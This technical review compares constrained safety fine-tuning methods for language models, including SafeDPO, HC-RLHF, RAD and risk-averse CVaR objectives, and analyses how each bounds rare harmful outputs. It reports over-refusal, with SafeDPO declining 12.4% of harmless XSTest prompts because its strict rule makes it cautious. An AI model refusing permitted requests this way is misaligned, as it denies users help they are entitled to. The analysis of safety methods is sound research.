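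SafeDPO reaches this policy, in theory, by editing the training data. Each example has two responses to a prompt, a label for which is more helpful, and a safety label for each. If the more helpful response is safe, SafeDPO leaves the pair unchanged. If only the less helpful response is safe, SafeDPO makes it the preferred one. If both are unsafe, SafeDPO discards the pair. Ordinary DPO then trains the model on the remaining pairs.

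Kim and colleagues also trained a version without the swap, which only removed the pairs with an unsafe winner. On the harmful prompts in XSTest, 26.5% of that version's answers were harmless, compared with 100% for SafeDPO.

In the first round of Safe RLHF's data, both responses were unsafe in about 44% of pairs. SafeDPO would discard those pairs and learn nothing from them, though they probably include many of the prompts most likely to draw out harmful answers.

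Kim and colleagues add a margin, an extra gap that training requires between a safe winner and an unsafe loser. They prove that it doesn't change the best policy, because the safe response wins every such comparison and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, with or without a margin. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if unsafe responses lose a finite amount of reward, the ordinary derivation of DPO produces the same term, with a margin equal to the penalty. A very large penalty makes training numerically unstable, so swapping and discarding pairs replaces it. On a model with half a billion parameters, Nguyen and colleagues tried penalties from 5 to 50 and found the best balance of helpfulness and safety at 30. At 40 and above, the policy became less helpful without becoming safer.

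Safe RLHF's unified cost model classified about 97% of SafeDPO's answers as safe, and the share stayed between 95.5% and 97.9% for models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated 100% as safe. Human annotators judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's, a difference of about two answers out of the 200 from each policy. The helpfulness scores were 0.499 for SafeDPO and 0.497 for Safe RLHF. By human judgment, SafeDPO, which aims for zero unsafe responses, did about as well as Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost.

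XSTest shows a clearer difference, with GPT-5.1 as the judge:

| Method | Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly | Harmless answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO refused 31 of 250 harmless prompts, and Safe RLHF refused 8. On 200 harmful prompts, Safe RLHF gave 31 harmful answers and SafeDPO gave none, though SafeDPO's true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's refusals to the strict rule, which makes the policy cautious when a harmless request looks like a dangerous one. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, the learned models scored best-of-N with a calibrated λ as more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless.

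### What the rule leaves to the score

A per-response constraint depends heavily on the cost model's accuracy near 0. Under the average constraint, a harmful answer that scores 0 is still worse than a refusal that scores −5, so training can favor the refusal. In the two-answer example, if B is mistakenly scored at 0, a λ of 1 reduces its probability to 0.3%. RePO's max(C, 0) gives both answers a cost of 0, so B stays at 28.8% whatever λ is. Without credit for safe answers, training can't use a suspiciously high score below the threshold as a sign of possible harm.

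A stricter threshold, such as C ≤ −3, would restore some of that warning, because B would violate it at a score of 0. It would also exclude more of the harmless answers, so the policy would refuse more often. SafeDPO relies on labels instead of a cost model, so an annotator's mistake can make a harmful answer the preferred one.

Training enforces the constraint only on the responses that appear during training. A response with a cost of 20 and a probability of one in 100,000 adds 0.0002 to the average of max(C, 0), and most batches would not include it. RePO's λ doesn't fall after a long run of safe batches, so a severe response that finally appears receives the full penalty, whereas Safe RLHF's λ may have dropped close to 0 by then. SafeDPO doesn't sample from the policy, so it trains only on responses that annotators labelled.

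These methods account for severity only through the learned score. RePO penalises an insult with a cost of 5 ten times as heavily as a working recipe for a poison that the cost model scores at 0.5. SafeDPO gives both the same label, and CS-RLHF's classifier would score both close to 1 if it recognised them. A policy satisfies the rule only if it never produces either, but real training stops short of that, and these objectives don't prioritise removing the recipe.

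## Bounding the tail, or bounding the average with confidence

Two easily confused approaches fall between a rule for every response and a limit on the average cost. HC-RLHF keeps the limit on the average but requires statistical evidence that the policy meets it. RAD and a few related methods replace the average with a statistic that gives the worst responses more weight. Because HC-RLHF still constrains the average, very safe responses can offset harmful ones, just as they can under Safe RLHF.

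### The held-out test in HC-RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues built HC-RLHF on the Seldonian framework, a 2019 template for algorithms that may break a stated limit only with a small probability, δ, which the developer chooses. The limit here is an average cost of at most τ, and δ is 0.1. The algorithm splits the prompts into a training set and a held-out set, and trains one candidate policy on the training set. The candidate then answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test turns the scores into an upper bound on the true average:

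U = average score + t · s / √m

Here m is the number of answers, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and a large m. The algorithm returns the policy if U is at or below τ, and otherwise returns "no solution found".

If 4,000 answers have a standard deviation of 8, the margin t · s/√m is 0.16. With a threshold of −4, a sample average of −4.3 therefore passes and one of −4.1 fails.

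The procedure should return a policy whose true average is above the limit in at most 10% of runs. This does not bound the share of unsafe responses. The guarantee also covers only a single test, so a developer who trained ten policies, each slightly over the limit, and tested each on fresh prompts could see at least one pass up to 65% of the time.

"No solution found" counts as safe by definition, but the developer may then go back to the base model, whose average cost could be above the threshold.

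A policy that only just met the limit in training would often fail the test, so HC-RLHF trains under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K · s ≤ τ, with K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m

B is the number of responses in a training step. The factors 4 and 2 are tuned by hand and compensate for repeatedly checking the policy against the same data during training. If B counts the 128 responses that the four GPUs generate together, K is about 0.5. With a standard deviation of 8, training has to hold the average about 4 points below the threshold, 25 times the margin in the test.

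The standard deviation makes training somewhat sensitive to outliers. With an average of −12, a standard deviation of 8 and K = 0.5, a response that costs 20 incurs about twice the penalty it would under a plain average, relative to a typical response. Credit for low scores stops growing below −28. But a cost of 20 that occurs once in 10,000 responses raises the standard deviation by less than 0.01, so the constraint hardly changes.

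### What the HC-RLHF experiments support

Chittepu and colleagues ran the full procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with a threshold of 0 and 1,000 resampled training prompts per run. Every candidate passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. Zero failures in 30 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result only just supports the promised maximum of 10%. Because every candidate passed, the runs never produced "no solution found", and they are better evidence about the pessimistic training constraint than about the test. The paper reports no matching runs of Safe RLHF.

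A second experiment varied the threshold on Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 for the test:

| Threshold | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF meets it | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| HC-RLHF meets it | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each entry comes from one run, which Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge is too few to estimate a failure rate. Safe RLHF aims at the threshold itself, so it can easily finish slightly above it, while HC-RLHF aims several points lower. Safe RLHF might do as well with a threshold a few points lower, but the experiment doesn't test that.

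On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated the HC-RLHF version of Llama3.2-3B more harmless than the Safe RLHF version in 46% of comparisons and less harmless in 29%. It rated the HC-RLHF version more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%. A stricter constraint would be expected to reduce helpfulness, but some of the gain may come from HC-RLHF's use of REINFORCE as its training algorithm instead of Safe RLHF's PPO.

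### Rare outputs and 4,000 samples

The chance that 4,000 independent answers contain no example of an output that occurs once in 10,000 is

(1 − 1/10,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 67%

The test has a 1.8% chance of missing an output that occurs once in 1,000 answers, and a 96% chance of missing one that occurs once in 100,000. It would need about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing an output that occurs once in 10,000.

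Including a high-cost output in the sample would rarely change the test result. Suppose 3,999 answers score −12 and one scores 20. The upper bound on the average is then −11.98. If 100 of the 4,000 answers score 20, the bound is −11.1, still below a threshold of −9. The test is correct in both cases, because the average is that low.

The t-test could fail if costs measured damage, because it assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve. That is a good approximation for thousands of scores between −12 and 20, but not when a few responses account for most of the total cost. Suppose every response costs 0 except one in 10,000, which costs 100,000. The true average is 10. In 67% of samples the costly response is absent, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0, and the policy passes a test with a threshold of 5. The error rate would be at least 67%, although the procedure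 is meant to limit it to 10%.

Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume a bell curve but requires a known range of scores. The margin is the range times √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). With 4,000 answers, it is 0.54 for a range of 32 points and about 1,700 for a range of 100,000, and no useful policy could satisfy the latter.

The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as the held-out set contains. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful prompts could become more common after release, or that users could reword them to avoid detection.

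A held-out test could search for rare outputs more efficiently than the one in HC-RLHF. The reweighting method of Angell and colleagues matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they used its estimates for known requests to predict average and worst-case harm on untested ones. HC-RLHF does not separately limit the probability of a harmful answer, but a developer could add such a limit.

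### Quantiles and dominance

RAD uses quantiles to compare the policy's cost distribution with the reference model's. If 90% of a policy's responses have a cost of 3 or less, its 0.9-quantile is 3, written Q(0.9) = 3. Q(0.5) is the median, and Q(q) for q close to 1 describes the most harmful responses.

The reference model's costs have first-order stochastic dominance over the policy's if

Q_ref(q) ≥ Q_new(q) for every q between 0 and 1

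In other words, the policy exceeds any given cost level no more often than the reference model does. This would limit rare severe outputs relative to the reference model. If one in 10,000 of the reference model's responses had a cost of 20 or more, the policy could produce such responses at most that often.

Dominance is hard to train for, because it demands something of every quantile at once. Chittepu and colleagues, in the RAD paper, relax it to a surrogate, a single number that must reach a margin κ:

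average over q of max( Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0 ) ≥ κ

At each quantile, the surrogate measures how much the policy improves on the reference model, and it is 0 where the policy is worse. RAD sums these improvements and requires the total to be large, so a big enough improvement on ordinary responses satisfies the constraint whatever happens in the tail. The RePO penalty from the previous section instead applies the same function to excess harm, and training pushes the sum toward zero.

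Suppose the reference model's responses always have a cost of 0, and the new policy's responses have a cost of −20 in 99% of cases and 100 in the other 1%. The surrogate is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, well above the κ of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues use, while the cost of the worst response has risen from 0 to 100.

### What the weights change

RAD can also multiply each gap by a weight w(q) before averaging. The same weights define a spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of the quantiles whose weights average 1 and never fall as q rises. Equal weights give the mean. Weights of 10 on the worst tenth of responses and 0 elsewhere give CVaR, the average cost over that tenth. The weights can also rise smoothly, as in w(q) = 2q or w(q) = 3q².

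The paper's Corollary 3 states what the weighted surrogate guarantees. Let the reverse violation be the same weighted average with the roles swapped, counting only the quantiles where the new policy is worse. Then

fall in the risk measure = surrogate − reverse violation ≥ κ − reverse violation

The risk measure is certain to fall only if the reverse violation is smaller than κ, and it is certain to fall by the full κ only if the reverse violation is 0, which means full dominance on the quantiles that carry weight. In the example, with the cost of the worst 1% set first at 100 and then at 300:

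| Cost of the worst 1% | Risk measure | Surrogate | Reverse violation | Change in the risk measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Mean | 19.8 | 1 | −18.8 |
| 100 | CVaR, worst tenth | 18 | 10 | −8 |
| 300 | Mean | 19.8 | 3 | −16.8 |
| 300 | CVaR, worst tenth | 18 | 30 | +12 |

In the last row, the constraint designed to reduce CVaR holds with room to spare, and CVaR gets worse by 12.

Chittepu and colleagues say that the reverse violation typically approaches zero near convergence. They report only the net difference between two policies' risk measures, so their results don't show whether this happened. The training rule puts little direct pressure on the policy to reduce the reverse violation. A response earns credit, multiplied by λ, for each quantile at or above its own cost where the policy already beats the reference model. In the example, a response with a cost of −20 earns credit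 for 99% of the quantiles, while responses with costs of 1 and 100 earn none. The rule therefore discourages high-cost responses, but it discourages a cost of 1 as much as a cost of 100. The smoothing that makes the surrogate differentiable changes this only slightly.

A direct limit on CVaR, with no surrogate, would be considerably tighter than a limit on the mean. If no response costs less than −12, a limit of −3 on the mean allows up to 28% of responses to cost 20. The same limit on the average of the worst tenth allows 2.8%, and on the average of the worst hundredth, 0.28%. Making the tail ten times smaller cuts the allowed rate tenfold but makes the estimate noisier. In a batch of 128 responses, the worst hundredth is a single response. To exclude outputs that occur once in 10,000 responses, the developer would need to estimate the average of a tail that is missing from most batches.

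### Results for RAD

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven kinds of weighting and compared the results with Safe RLHF at a threshold of −10. The cost model, whose zero point may be arbitrary, classified responses to the BeaverTails test prompts as safe or unsafe. GPT-4o-mini picked the less harmful of two answers to prompts from HarmBench, an adversarial set not used in training. The table shows five of the weightings, with the standard deviation over three random seeds. The second column gives the share of total weight that falls on the worst 1% of responses.

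| Weights | Weight on worst 1% | Safe share | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / lose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1% | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 38.0 ± 6.9 / 22.2 ± 15.0 / 39.8 ± 8.4 |
| Linear | 2% | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 34.2 ± 2.8 / 37.0 ± 12.8 / 28.9 ± 13.4 |
| Power | 3% | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 30.4 ± 2.0 / 48.9 ± 1.1 / 20.7 ± 2.7 |
| Exponential | 3% | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 28.0 ± 6.1 / 52.2 ± 7.0 / 19.9 ± 2.2 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 10% | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 28.6 ± 7.8 / 46.5 ± 2.1 / 24.9 ± 6.6 |

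Safe RLHF's safe share was 0.93, with almost no spread. RAD with equal weights did no better, which suggests that emphasizing high quantiles matters more than comparing distributions. A version that targeted only the 0.9-quantile did worst, at 0.88 ± 0.10, and varied most between seeds.

The CVaR version had a better tail than Safe RLHF and a worse mean. The net difference in the risk measure, where positive values favour the CVaR version, was +56.6 ± 10.4 when weighted toward the worst tenth and −12.5 ± 2.8 with equal weights. These figures include an arbitrary scaling factor, so only their signs and relative spread are meaningful. The reward model also scored the CVaR version's answers as less helpful than Safe RLHF's more often than not. Some developers would accept this loss of helpfulness for a better tail.

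On HarmBench, the CVaR version's lead of 28.6% to 24.9% is smaller than the spread between seeds. The power and exponential weights have clearer leads. The judge only picked the less harmful of two answers, so none of these figures measures how bad the worst answers were. As with HC-RLHF, the training algorithm also differed from Safe RLHF's, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.

### Risk within a single response

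*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a risk measure at every token. Its method, RSA, extends SACPO, which trains first on helpfulness and then on safety. In the theory, the value of a partly written response, for both reward and cost, depends on the tail of its possible continuations and is calculated backward from the last token.

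This nested calculation is much more conservative than taking CVaR once over finished responses. Suppose a response has two tokens, each with an independent 10% chance of going wrong, and the response costs 100 if both do and 0 otherwise. The average cost is 1, and the average over the worst tenth of responses is 10. The nested version starts with the second token. If the first token went wrong, the worst tenth of continuations costs 100. The worst tenth of first tokens are the ones that went wrong, so the nested risk is also 100. Over hundreds of tokens, the calculation can give great weight to extremely improbable sequences.

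Zhang and colleagues train with the DPO loss on harmlessness comparisons, plus a term that applies the risk measure to log( π_r / π ) at each token, where π_r is the policy trained on helpfulness and π is the one in training. The loss does not use a cost model or calculate a cost. If the risk measure were a plain average, the added term would be the KL divergence between the two policies. In practice, RSA therefore controls the tail of how far safety training moves the policy from the helpful one, separately for each prompt. This is relevant to one of their stated aims, preventing training from degrading the model's abilities, but its link to rare severe harm is indirect.

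The derivation also gives the cost term in the final policy a plus sign, as though it were a safety score, so it is unclear which tail of the cost the theory covers. As in SACPO, the developer supplies λ, so no step checks whether the average cost meets a threshold.

In tests on Alpaca-7B, DeepSeek-R1 judged answers to the same two sets of prompts SACPO's developers had used. RSA variants took the top five places for helpfulness. For harmlessness, a SACPO variant came first with an Elo rating of 1471, and the best RSA variant had 1443. Zhang and colleagues cite RSA's narrower range of harmlessness scores as evidence that it suppresses rare, severe outputs. With one answer to each of the 83 safety prompts, though, a test has a 43% chance of missing an output that occurs once in 100 answers.

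They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 multi-turn interactions across 27 risk scenarios. The CVaR version correctly passed 49.1% of safe cases (specificity), compared with 22.9% for SACPO, and caught 81% of unsafe cases (recall), compared with 83% for SACPO. The improvement is in recognising risk, which is a different skill from not producing harmful text.

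### A policy with an adjustable tail

Another approach drops the constraint and optimizes the tail directly in the objective. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) presented RA-RLHF, which ranks sampled responses by reward and updates the policy on the lowest-scoring ones. In sentiment and toxicity tests, very aggressive risk aversion raised reward but also perplexity, a sign of less natural text.

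RA-RLHF needs a new policy for each risk level. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one policy that takes the risk level α as an input. Here α is the fraction of worst outcomes that counts, so α = 0.1 means the worst tenth. For each prompt, the policy maximises the average of the worst α of its outcomes, where an outcome G is the reward minus the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues use a known formula for this:

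CVaR_α(G) = max over η of ( η − (1/α) · E[ max(η − G, 0) ] )

The best η is the cut-off between the tail and the rest of the distribution. Suppose G is 5 in 90% of cases and −10 in the other 10%, and α = 0.2. At η = 5 the formula gives 5 − 5 × 0.1 × 15 = −2.5, which is the average of the worst fifth, half at −10 and half at 5. All outcomes above η count the same, so an extremely safe answer can't make up for a harmful one to the same prompt. Each point of expected shortfall below η lowers the result by 1/α points. A small added network predicts η for each prompt and risk level.

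Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, with only 70 million parameters. In the safety task, the reward was the Safe RLHF cost model's score with its sign reversed, so higher is safer. The table gives the average over the worst fraction of responses:

| Policy | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| RA-RLHF, trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
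| RA-RLHF, trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| RA-RLHF, one policy per level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned policy | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The spread across five seeds was about 0.2. The single policy nearly matched the separately trained ones, at levels not used in its training. The comparison between the two fixed RA-RLHF policies is more relevant to the question of averages. The policy trained on nearly the whole distribution did about 3 points worse on the worst fifth of responses than the one trained on the tail, although the two were within half a point of each other on the worst 80%. This is fairly direct evidence that an objective close to the average can neglect the tail. Because the task rewarded only harmlessness, the comparison doesn't show how much improving the tail would reduce helpfulness.

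Liu and colleagues also had another model, Gemma 4 31B, compare the answers. The separately trained policies beat the risk-conditioned one in 52% to 56% of comparisons, so the evidence for a near-tie does not come from the cost model alone.

The method has no threshold, so it improves the tail without guaranteeing any particular level. Liu and colleagues say there is no accepted way to choose α, and that someone could raise it to make a model less careful. They recommend that developers of high-stakes systems restrict users to a tested range of α.

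### One prompt's tail or everyone's

RAD pools the responses to all prompts before selecting the worst ones. Risk-conditioned fine-tuning selects the worst responses to each prompt, then averages over prompts. Suppose a policy's responses always have a cost of −12 on nine prompts in ten and 20 on the tenth. Because every response to a given prompt has the same cost, averaging the per-prompt tails gives −8.8, the same as the ordinary average cost, and the easy prompts offset the dangerous one as before. When responses are pooled across prompts, the worst tenth have an average cost of 20.

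If one group of prompts fills the worst tenth of a pooled distribution, the rest carries no weight, so a policy could become moderately more harmful on every other prompt without raising CVaR. The smoother weights in RAD avoid this by giving every quantile some weight, but they put less emphasis on the extremes.

### The tail of a learned score

Each of these methods relies on a learned signal to determine which responses fall in the tail it controls. HC-RLHF, RAD and the safety task in risk-conditioned fine-tuning all use a cost model, and RSA learns from annotators' comparisons. If the cost model scores a harmful answer too low, that answer does not appear in the tail. Suppose refusals score −5, a dangerous recipe mistakenly scores −8, and training raises the recipe's share of responses from 0.1% to 10%. No quantile of the cost rises and some fall, so the new policy satisfies even full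 dominance.

The tail can also exclude a harmful answer that the cost model scores as unsafe, because the score does not measure how much damage an answer could do. If a tenth of responses are crude insults that score 15 and a few are working poison recipes that score 6, the worst tenth consists entirely of insults, and CVaR at that level gives the recipes no weight.

Liu and colleagues suggest having people score a set of responses to each prompt and averaging the worst of them. That would remove the cost model from the evaluation, though not from training. People would have to score 100 responses per prompt to have ten in the worst tenth, and 100,000 to have ten in the worst ten-thousandth.
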